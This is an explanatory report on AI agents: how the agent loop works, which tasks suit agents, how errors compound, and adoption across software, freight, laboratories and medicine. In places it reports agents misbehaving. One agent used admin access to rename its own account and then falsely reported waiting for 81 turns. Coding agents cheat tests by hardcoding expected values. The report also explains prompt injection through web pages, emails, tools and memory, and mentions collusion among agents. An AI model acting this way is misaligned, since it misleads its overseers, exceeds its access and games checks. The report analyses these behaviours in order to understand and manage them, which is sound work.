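# AI agents across the economy: where they are adopted and what can go wrong in each sector

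## What an AI agent does, and which tasks suit it

An AI agent is a language model equipped with tools that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. A language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can hold a conversation, answer questions and write computer code. By itself it produces only text, but with tools it can rewrite a file, book a lorry or start an experiment. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, a company's order system or the control interface of a laboratory robot. Each use of a tool is called a tool call. Software developers adopted agents first and use them most, while finance, logistics and laboratory science have followed more slowly.

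*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unauthorised agents on their computers, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act. Its working definition of an agent is software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. A commercial coding assistant fits this definition, and so does a home-made script of a few dozen lines. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) excludes single calls to a model and fixed automation scripts that do not change course when their observations change. For example, a system that reads a customer's reply about an overdue invoice and works out what to do next is an agent, while a script that just emails every customer with an overdue invoice is not.

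### The agent loop

The program around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, does the mechanical part of the work. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which carries the design of coding agents over to robots, sets out the loop in a few lines:

1. The harness gathers the context: the instructions, the record of what has happened so far, and any fresh information.
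2. The model reads the context and picks the next action by writing out a tool call.
3. The harness runs the tool call.
4. The harness adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again. A reply without a tool call ends the task.

An agent asked to fix a shop's website that wrongly charges tax on gift cards might search the code for the tax calculation, open the file it finds, run the existing tests, change a line and run the tests again. If the second run shows a new failure in the refund code, the next tool call will probably open that code. Nobody wrote these steps in advance. An action sequence is a task laid out this way, as a chain of steps that each depend on the result of the one before.

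*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the loop "easy to draw and hard to validate". At every turn the model has to choose a sensible subgoal, fill in the details of the tool call, notice when the material it has read is incomplete or hostile, keep track of the relevant facts, and stop for the right reason. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that repeatedly failed to meet these demands in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which had an administrator's login to the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague but addressed it to Alex, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. It never copied the repository or changed its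 account name back.

### States, actions, transitions and rewards

Researchers describe such tasks with the Markov decision process, a mathematical framework from the 1950s. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applies it to language agents, where the states include web pages and tool outputs, and the actions are clicks, tool calls and written replies. The symbols below follow *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025).

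| Symbol | Meaning | In the gift-card example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$, $s_t$ | the set of possible states; the state at step $t$ | all the files as they stand, and the record of the work so far |
| $\mathcal{A}$, $a_t$ | the set of possible actions; the action at step $t$ | opening a file, changing a line, running the tests |
| $\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ | the transition: the probability of each next state, given the present state and action | an edit changes the file almost for certain; a test that relies on a slow server may pass or fail |
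| $R$, $r_t$ | the reward function; the reward (a number) received at step $t$ | 1 if every test passes at the end, otherwise 0 |
| $\mu$ | the probabilities of the possible starting states | which bug report the agent receives |
| $\mathcal{T}$, $T$ | the states that end the task; the number of the last step | the agent hands in its change |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards | usually 1 |
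| $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ | the policy: the probability that the agent picks each action in a given state | the behaviour of the trained model |

A run then produces a trajectory $\tau = s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, and the aim of training is a policy with the highest possible expected total reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The sum adds up the rewards from the first step to the last. The factor $\gamma^t$ shrinks later rewards more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward at step 10 counts for about 35% of its original value. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce, which vary because both the policy and the transitions involve chance. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) explains that for tasks with automatically checked answers, the reward comes only at the end and $\gamma$ is usually 1. The sum then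 has a single term, and if success scores 1 and failure 0, the expected total reward is the probability of success.

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as a message already sent. In practice an agent seldom sees the whole state, only an observation, such as one file out of four thousand. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists this partial view as one of two main differences between training an agent and training a chatbot on people's preferences. The other is length, because the chatbot's task is the special case $T = 1$, with one prompt and one scored answer.

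### Feedback in training and at work

A feedback signal measures how well a step or a whole task went. An agent depends on these signals at two different times.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and each attempt is scored. The training procedure then adjusts the strengths of the network's connections so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the variant that matters most here, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use where answers can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and code. A program scores the attempts, so nobody has to read them. The weakness is that a single score after a hundred steps doesn't show which steps led to it, and finding out takes many attempts.

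While an agent works, feedback such as a failed test, an error message or a declined payment enters its context and can influence its next choice, but ordinarily doesn't change the underlying neural network. The feedback helps only if the agent uses it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the evaluation group METR compared failed runs of older and newer models. The newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, but agents still seemed to struggle without clear feedback.

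More recent evidence suggests that agents often fail to use good feedback. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from public collections. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those. People have not yet checked the annotations, and a sample of failed runs cannot show how often agents fail. The finding is consistent with an experiment they cite, in which researchers planted faults in an agent's tools. Agents reported the problem 91% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error message, but 59% of the time when it returned a believable but false value. Prices and instrument readings can easily give agents false values of this kind.

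### What makes a task suitable

A task suits an agent when software can carry out the actions, someone can check the outcome quickly and with little effort, the agent can practise without hurting anyone, and a wrong action can be undone without too much trouble or expense.

An agent acts through tool calls, so work done by phone, on paper forms or with hand-held pipettes needs a software interface before an agent can do it.

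The most theory has been written about how easily a task can be checked. Many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five parts: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution takes seconds to check, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks the solution's real quality (which Wei calls low noise), and the check can rank solutions by degree instead of only passing or failing them. Wei's counterexample is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test.

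"Law" is a strong word for this, because part of the evidence comes from a selected set of tasks. AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check, but Wei also remarks that a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular. Karpathy's *Verifiability* makes a similar case but allows for exceptions, since a model may learn an uncheckable task by imitation or by generalising from other things. For an agent to practise a task, Karpathy writes, the environment must be resettable (each attempt can start from the same place), efficient (the agent can make a great many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt).

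Reversibility matters more in deployment than in training, because it determines how much harm an uncaught error does. Wang and colleagues note that an engineer can reset a test database, "but a sent message stays sent". Even trying again can do harm. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation is lost, the payment may still have gone through, and a second attempt may pay twice. In one benchmark that they cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. In another, attaching a unique key to every request, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

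### A software bug, a freight price and a laboratory assay

Fixing a bug meets nearly all of these conditions. The code, the tests and the editing tools are already software. Running the tests takes seconds or minutes and costs almost nothing, an agent can practise on a thousand copies of the project at once, and version control can restore any earlier state of the files. However, tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and once the repaired program runs on the live website, it can charge real customers or overwrite real records.

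Pricing a freight load looks similar but is much harder to learn. A broker quotes a shipper a price for moving goods from one place to another, then pays a trucking company to do it. The quote is an email or an entry in a booking system, so software access is no obstacle. The broker may find out within minutes whether the shipper accepts, but not what price would have won a refused load or how much more the shipper would have paid for an accepted one. The broker learns the profit only after finding a truck, and sometimes only after delivery. Practice is also difficult because old records contain shippers' responses only to the prices brokers actually quoted, so a simulator has to guess the responses to all other prices. A broker can often withdraw a quote before the shipper accepts it, but afterwards may have to either take a loss or anger the customer.

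An assay is a test that measures some property of a sample, for example how strongly a chemical compound blocks an enzyme. Most laboratories fail even the first condition, because people do the work by hand. Cloud laboratories meet it, because users operate their automated equipment remotely through software. The outcome is a number from an instrument. In one respect it is better feedback than a freight price, because the scientist can run controls, which are samples whose correct result is known in advance. It is also slower and more expensive to get. A run may take hours or days and uses up reagents, and measurements vary enough that one run is rarely conclusive. Software can simulate the robot's movements but cannot reliably predict the biological result. A spoiled run wastes a day if there is plenty of sample left, but the assay cannot be repeated if the sample came from a patient's only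 biopsy.

### How errors add up

Long action sequences punish small error rates. Suppose a task has $N$ steps, all of them necessary, and each is right with probability $p$. If the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one has no bearing on the others, the chance of getting all of them right is $p^N$. At 99% reliability per step,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so an agent that is almost always right at each step finishes a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. The chance drops below one half at step 69.

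Now add a check after each step that catches and repairs nine errors in ten. The rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

The check helps as much as a tenfold improvement in the model would, assuming that the repairs work and the check never damages a correct step.

Both calculations assume that steps fail independently, and actual success rates can be higher or lower than this assumption implies. One reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent never fails on half of all tasks and has a 98% success rate per step on the other half, the average per-step rate is still 99%, yet about 57% of hundred-step tasks succeed. This is more than the simple formula predicts because the failures are concentrated in the harder tasks.

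An agent's early errors can also lead to later ones. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted wrong results into a model's record of its earlier work, and its later accuracy fell. They also use a simple mathematical model, with invented percentages, to show how much recovery matters. Errors enter at 3% of steps, and at each later step an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of causing irreversible failure. If the agent cannot recover, about one run in ten avoids such failure over a hundred steps. If it has a 25% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the error, about six in ten runs avoid it.

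Researchers have disagreed about whether AI agents fail at a steady rate. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that they might, in which case an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that a falling failure rate fitted every model better. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that success rates plotted against task length cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were common to the short and long versions.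 Much of the drop seems to come from the longer lists in the long version's prompt, but a step's reliability still depended on the length of the task around it, which Ord's original formula rules out.

For much useful work, businesses need something like 99% reliability on the task as a whole. Ord points out that two curves fit the existing data about equally well but give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty for how long a task an agent can complete at that level.

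Adding more checks helps less than you would expect from how many errors each one catches, because checks that read the same inputs tend to miss the same errors. A second check that also catches nine errors in ten would raise success from 90% to 99% only if it caught nine in ten of the errors that the first one missed. If it missed all the same errors, success would stay at 90%. A second check is more useful when it uses new information, such as the bank's own record of a payment instead of the agent's account of it.

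The extra check is often a human in the loop, a person who approves an agent's actions or can stop them. The less an agent needs such a person, the greater its autonomy. In a study of 86 deployed systems that Wang and colleagues cite, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. By the simple formula, ten steps that are each 99% reliable will all succeed about 90% of the time, so limiting the steps between human checks is a sensible response to compounding errors. But people also miss errors. In a controlled study, 36 participants who oversaw a coding agent were confident while overlooking defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects.

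### Proxies

These checks seldom measure exactly what people want. They measure a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim, and an agent can satisfy the proxy without achieving the aim. The website's owner wants correct tax on gift cards, but the test suite checks only whether certain calculations return certain numbers. An agent could pass the tests by writing those numbers straight into the code, and researchers have caught coding agents cheating on tests in similar ways.

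An agent need not be malicious for this to happen. Training makes whatever scored well more likely, so it reinforces a loophole as much as a good solution with the same score. The more attempts the agent makes, the more likely it is to find the loophole. This is why low noise belongs on Wei's list, but it is also the property that fast, cheap checks are most likely to lack.

Freight pricing shows the trade-off. An agent rewarded for each accepted quote will learn to quote too low, while one rewarded for the margin on each accepted load will learn to quote high and lose most of the business. Profit over a quarter is much closer to what the broker wants, but it arrives months late and also depends on fuel prices and the weather, so it is a poor measure of any single quote. The enzyme assay has a similar problem. Many assays measure a glow, and some compounds glow by themselves, so an agent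 looking for the brightest samples may collect compounds that have no effect on the enzyme. A second assay that works on a different principle would expose most of them, but it requires another run.

### Four kinds of harm

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort AI risks by who or what is at fault, because different causes need different remedies. They warn that the categories overlap and do not cover everything. With one adjustment, their scheme fits agents in ordinary business.

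Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose. In the DeepMind scheme the culprit is the user, such as a hacker who employs an agent to attack a power network. With agents, the user can also be the victim. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a supplier's email or the description of a tool, to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. This can work because the model receives both its owner's instructions and the outsider's text as words in its context, and may follow the outsider's text as if it came from the owner. Bengio and colleagues regard such attacks as particularly hard to defend against, because the hostile text arrives in content that neither the user nor the developer controls. An injected instruction that is saved in an agent's memory can also take effect in a later session.

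Mistakes are harms that nobody intended and that the system gave no sign of foreseeing. In DeepMind's example, an agent running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance and burns it out. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, with testing and gradual deployment, to prevent most mistakes, and they don't pursue the subject further. But they are concerned with harm on the scale of humanity, and much smaller mistakes can put a freight broker out of business.

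In the third kind of harm, the agent pursues a proxy or an unintended goal. Shah and colleagues use the term "misalignment" only for systems that knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent, in a very broad sense of "knowingly". The category here is broader and includes the underpricing freight agent whether or not it represents the broker's losses in any way. Unlike an agent that makes a mistake, an agent causing this kind of harm is doing well by the measure it learned from, so a more capable agent may do more damage. Individual cases can be hard to classify. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" may have made a mistake, or it may have found an easy way to make the name appear in the chat.

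Problems can arise among many agents even when each one behaves acceptably. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide them into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents that should compete, such as sellers in a market, cooperate instead. Errors can also pass from one agent to the next. Because many companies build on the same few models, their agents may fail in the same way at the same time. For example, if ten brokers' agents all misread the same fuel-price report, the whole market misprices and no single quote stands out. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that evidence of such shared failures in deployed systems was limited, but expected the risk to grow as multi-agent systems become more common.

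## Where agents are used, and why software came first

Nobody has a full count of the AI agents in use across the economy, because companies rarely publish what their agents do and a model's developer sees only the traffic through its own service. The best evidence comes from two early 2026 studies. One counted the tools published for agents, and the other sampled the tool calls agents made. Both found software work far ahead of every other field, but the main company survey of the same year found no lead for software.

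### Counting published tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein collected them for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. All of the tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. To let agents read a calendar or operate a web browser, a developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers the necessary tools to any compatible agent.

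Stein searched GitHub, the website where programmers share code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and that at least one user had marked with a star, then added servers from a registry called Smithery. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove documentation and unrelated code, and also dropped duplicates and servers that did not clearly describe their tools. That left 19,388 servers, with about nine tools each.

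The same model then classified every tool by the type of work it supports and by its effect. It matched tools to types of work using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. It sorted effects into three categories. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each, and agreed with the model on the type of work 78% of the time and on the effect 81%. However, they often disagreed with each other about the type of work, so the figures for small categories are less reliable than the one for software.

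| Type of work | Share of tools | Share of server downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Software development and other IT | 67% | 90% |
| Business management, finance and customer service | 18% | 5% |
| Scientific research and technical analysis | 5% | 3% |
| Art and culture | 3% | under 1% |
| Education and human resources | 1% | under 1% |
| Everything else, including logistics and healthcare | 5% | 1% |

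Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months, mostly because of tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Total downloads grew from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Download records don't show what these general tools are used for. A browser tool can help a programmer test a website or a clerk book a lorry, so some of software's 90% may be office work.

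Downloads are a poor measure of use. A download shows that someone installed a server, but not whether an agent ever called its tools. A programmer who sets up a new virtual machine each day may download the same server each time, and a server that a company hosts online can handle a million calls without being downloaded. Stein found download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and had to assume that each installation used every tool on the server once. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. On Smithery, which counts actual uses, IT tools made up 80% of the total in the first eight months of 2025, so software does lead, though by somewhat less than the downloads suggest.

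Newer figures are not yet available from this source. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, comes with a monitoring dashboard, but its data also stops in February 2026. The summary puts the starting share of action tools at 24% instead of 27%.

### Counting tool calls

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service through which other companies build Claude into their own products. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and business intelligence each accounted for no more than a few per cent.

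Claude read each call in context, rated the risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, and assessed whether a person was involved. By its assessment, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop for 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

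These numbers are only partly reassuring. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying records, though they could test the method on internal data. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for example when a user's message was only text for the agent to moderate. The 73% is therefore an upper limit on the involvement that Claude could see, although some customers may have people check the work later, where Anthropic can't observe it. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones. The irreversible actions, at 0.8% of the sample, number about 8,000.

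Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and published the ones with the highest average risk or autonomy. Several come from outside software.

| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
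| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |

Unsupervised cryptocurrency trading oddly scored as less risky than a bug fix. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level and treats the scores as rough comparisons. Anthropic also could not tell whether the trades and the chemicals were real or simulated. The clusters are good evidence that people have at least tried connecting agents to laboratories, medical records and markets, but weak evidence of how many agents work there.

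Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares its coding agent, Claude Code, with its other Claude products. People writing a blog post or article typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat products but gave one instruction in Claude Code. The underlying tasks were similar, so the product seems to affect how much people delegate. In a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

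### Why company surveys look different

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. They asked which parts of an organisation were scaling AI agents, rather than experimenting with or piloting them. IT came first at 12%, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%. Service operations and product development were each at 9%, marketing and sales at 8%, and human resources at 7%. Supply chain management, corporate finance, and risk and legal work were each at 5%, and manufacturing was at 3%. The respondents came from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the survey.

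All the growth was in big companies. Among organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, the share scaling agents somewhere in the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while it stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in one source but ranks third in another, mainly because the first is a usage record that counts activity and the second is a survey that counts organisations. Suppose ten companies use agents to fix code and ten others use them to answer staff questions about holiday policy. If every company gives its agents the same number of tasks, and a code fix takes 100 tool calls while an answer takes five, software accounts for half of the companies but 95% of the calls. Anthropic acknowledges that sampling by tool call gives extra weight to work that takes many calls.

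The results also depend on how the question is worded. About two in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations were scaling software coding agents, roughly twice the share that reported scaling agents in software engineering. McKinsey asked about agents in a given part of the business only if respondents had already reported regular AI use there, and some respondents may not think of a coding assistant as an agent. The mix of companies also lowers the average. In the previous year's survey, reported in McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*, the share scaling agents in software engineering was 24% among technology companies. Respondents can also be wrong about what their colleagues do, and *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) notes that surveys tend to understate AI use.

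Usage records have their own bias, because each reflects one product's customers. Stein compiled figures from several of these records on the share of activity that falls under computing and mathematical occupations.

| Source | Period | Computing and mathematical work |
|---|---|---|
| World employment, for comparison | 2023–2024 | 1.8% |
| Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot | January–September 2024 | 6.5% |
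| Comet, Perplexity's web-browsing agent | July–October 2025 | 30.4% |
| Claude's chat product | November 2025 | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT | May 2024–June 2025 | 36.6% |
| Claude, as built into other products | November 2025 | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for models | May–November 2025 | 58.0% |
| Downloads of public agent tools | November 2024–February 2026 | 92.0% |

The methods differ, so small gaps mean little, but the share of computing work rises steeply towards products that only a programmer would use. Comet is probably the fairest test, because it is an agent that anyone can use without writing code. Computing work still makes up 30% of Comet's queries, about 17 times computing's share of the world's jobs.

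Stein cites a survey of agent developers that found a much narrower gap between sectors. Among 69 respondents, 48% had deployed agents for technology tasks, 44% for finance and banking, and 42% for corporate services. The categories overlap, and the sample is small. Still, the survey fits with the McKinsey results. Agents are present in many sectors, but agent work is concentrated in software.

### Checkable results and digital access

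The simplest explanation for that volume is that software work meets nearly all the conditions that make a task suitable for an agent. If that were the only reason, agents should have spread about as fast in other jobs that software can carry out and check.

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for traces of actual delegation, occupation by occupation. They collected about 888,000 skill files from GitHub. A skill file contains written instructions for a recurring job, which an agent reads when it has that job to do, so each file suggests that somebody has tried to hand the job over. Lee and colleagues turned the description in each file, and each task in O\*NET, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar they were. The score for an occupation $j$ is

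$$A_j = \sum_{t} w_{jt}\, m_t$$

where the sum runs over the tasks in the occupation, $w_{jt}$ is the importance of task $t$ (the weights add up to 1) and $m_t$ is the average similarity between that task and all the skill files. Computer programmers came top with 0.191, followed by software testers and management analysts. Oral surgeons came last with 0.041, and roofers and dental hygienists were also near the bottom.

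The formula's weakness is that it averages over all the files, so it measures how closely a task resembles the average skill file on GitHub, and programmers wrote many of those files. A single excellent skill for customs paperwork would hardly change the score for customs clerks. However, Lee and colleagues found similar patterns in a separate collection of skills from a commercial marketplace, which gives the ranking some support.

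They also compared their index with earlier ones. It correlated most strongly (0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking) with an index of how well tasks suit reinforcement learning, which relies on automatic scoring. The correlation with people's actual use of Claude was only 0.26. This supports the idea that checkable work attracts agents, although their index and the reinforcement learning index could both reflect something simpler, such as whether a job is done at a desk.

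*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) provides the stronger evidence against a purely technical explanation. Two language models rated all 18,796 tasks in O\*NET by how much of each an agent could do with the technology of October 2026. A task was partly delegable if an agent could do substantial parts of it from start to finish but a person still had to do an essential step or correct the work, and fully delegable if the person only had to assign it and accept the result. Weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.2% of task time was at least partly delegable and 2.5% was fully delegable. Full delegation was most likely for tasks that the models estimated would take a person about 12 minutes.

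Software does not stand out in these ratings. Payroll clerks, transport clerks, accounting assistants and database designers all reach 100%, meaning that an agent could do a substantial part of every task in the job. If technical ability decided adoption, freight offices would use agents as much as software companies do. The absolute numbers are somewhat uncertain, because one model's ratings gave a world figure of 35.3% and the other's gave 51.4%, and the index takes the lower rating wherever they disagree. However, human raters led by one of the two researchers mostly agreed with the index on a sample of 300 tasks.

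Lack of access may be holding back the use of agents in clerical work. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also had the models flag barriers to delegation. The usual barrier was physical in manual jobs, but in office jobs it was access, meaning that the task depends on systems, data or places an agent would not normally reach. This applied to between 64% and 74% of the work. Similarly, Somerstep and colleagues found that at most a third of the software products O\*NET lists for different jobs had a matching MCP server. A programmer's agent can start with a folder of files and a command line, but a payroll clerk's agent needs a login to the payroll system, the bank and the time-recording software. Each may belong to a different vendor with its own rules about automated access. Tools that operate a browser or a whole computer avoid some of these barriers, which is probably one reason for their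 growth.

Agents also fail at office tasks. Somerstep and colleagues used Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, to generate nearly 5,000 test scenarios in nine occupations, simulate the tools, and attempt the tasks. The model usually followed the right overall sequence of steps, but made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. It could still complete more of the work than people in those occupations seemed to be asking AI to do. This comparison is rough, because the same model filled all three roles and the data on what people ask came from older ChatGPT conversations.

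### Developers building for themselves

Programmers adopted agents before clerical workers did, even though clerical tasks seem just as easy to delegate. The best explanation is that a programmer who finds a chore tedious can write a tool for it in an afternoon and judge for herself whether it works, while a payroll clerk with the same idea has to persuade the IT department or wait for a vendor.

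Agents have increased programmers' advantage. Stein looked for signs of AI assistance in the first month of each MCP server's history, such as a coding agent credited as co-author. The share of new servers with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, not counting unlabelled help. Developers are therefore using agents to build tools that make agents more useful to developers, a more direct feedback loop than in any other occupation.

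It is hard to say how much of software's lead comes from this. Programmers habitually publish GitHub projects, skill files and MCP servers, so the behaviour that would make them early adopters also makes them easy to count. An accountant who has set up an agent to reconcile invoices is unlikely to post the instructions on GitHub. But the Comet figures, which do not depend on users publishing anything, also show a large lead.

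Lee and colleagues found another pattern that technical ability cannot explain. Their index rises with pay for occupations that need a bachelor's degree or less, but falls for those that need a master's degree or more. For the second group, it stays lower after they allow for what current AI tools can do. They suggest that work in these occupations may be hard to specify in advance, or that senior professionals can decide how quickly to turn their work into written routines. Because their data come from a single point in time, the researchers cannot tell these explanations apart. Either way, programmers look unusual among well-paid workers in how eagerly they have written down their routines for machines to follow.

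Software's advantage may not last. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. A logistics company that can build its own software no longer has to wait for a vendor to connect an agent to its booking system.

### What an error costs

Companies also have to consider what happens when the agent is wrong. For a single task, the expected gain from using an agent is roughly

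$$V = S - C - pL$$

where $S$ is the saving compared with having a person do the task, after paying for the agent; $C$ is the cost of checking the result; $p$ is the probability that an error gets past the check; and $L$ is the average loss when one does. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| Task | $S$ | $C$ | $p$ | $L$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | $50 | $10 | 2% | $200 | $50 − $10 − $4 = **$36** |
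| Paying a supplier, same check | $50 | $10 | 2% | $5,000 | $50 − $10 − $100 = **−$60** |
| Paying a supplier, stricter check | $50 | $25 | 0.4% | $5,000 | $50 − $25 − $20 = **$5** |

The agent is equally good at both jobs in the first two rows, but one is clearly worth automating and the other loses money. With a $10 check and a 2% error rate, the break-even loss is $2,000. A stricter check makes the payment agent just about worthwhile, but uses up most of the saving. Software does well on every term because tests keep $C$ and $p$ low, and version control keeps $L$ low until the code goes live.

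The sum leaves out the mistakes people make, so $p$ should be the agent's error rate minus the person's. An average loss is also a poor guide when a single error could bankrupt the company, or when somebody else bears the loss.

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) tries to estimate how much this kind of risk slows automation across the US labour market. Four openly available language models scored 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility, from 0 to 3, and for the consequences of failure, from 1 to 5. A formula combined these scores into an automation index between 0 and 1. An activity that could injure or kill someone got an index value of 0 however capable the AI was, and one with a severe risk of litigation got no more than 0.3. Each task took the lowest index value among its activities. On this basis, only 41 of 923 occupations had high exposure to automation.

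That result can't show that risk holds back adoption, because Gao and Huang built that effect into their formula. They describe the caps as rules of thumb that still need calibrating against insurance and settlement data. Their comparison with human judgment is more informative. They asked 31 experts to rate the risk of 100 activities. On the 34 activities where the models disagreed most with one another, experts in law, ethics and management gave an average risk of 2.86, against 2.51 from the models. On the activities where the models were unanimous, the same experts gave slightly lower ratings than the models, 3.65 against 3.80. So managers seem to be warier than the models when it is unclear what could go wrong, but may not be warier in general. Much of the work that companies are now considering for agents has unclear risks of this kind. Gao and Huang caution that the human and machine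 scales are not strictly comparable, and nobody in the study was making a real purchase.

In Stein's data, most action tools support occupations of middling consequence, such as computer systems administration. In high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to handle the safer parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. How consequential an occupation is explains only about 3% of the variation in how many action tools exist for it, so the consequences of errors seem to shape what agents do within a job more than which jobs they enter. Finance is the clearest exception, with more action tools than its stakes would predict and fast growth in tools that can make payments. This may be partly because many of its newer tools handle cryptocurrency, and people who trade cryptocurrency with their own money don't need anyone's approval.

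### Adoption by permission: Utah's prescribing pilots

Fixing a bug doesn't require a licence, but in medicine, law and parts of finance, regulations reserve certain actions for licensed people or firms. An agent cannot legally take over those actions until someone changes or suspends the rule. Financial regulators generally let firms decide how much authority to give an agent, while medicine has much stricter limits. Utah has been gradually loosening those limits and publishing the terms.

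The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, if the agency that regulates the industry also signs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that "the lines of who does what in medicine are kind of sacred". He also said that the state's Department of Commerce, which includes the office, draws and redraws such lines all the time.

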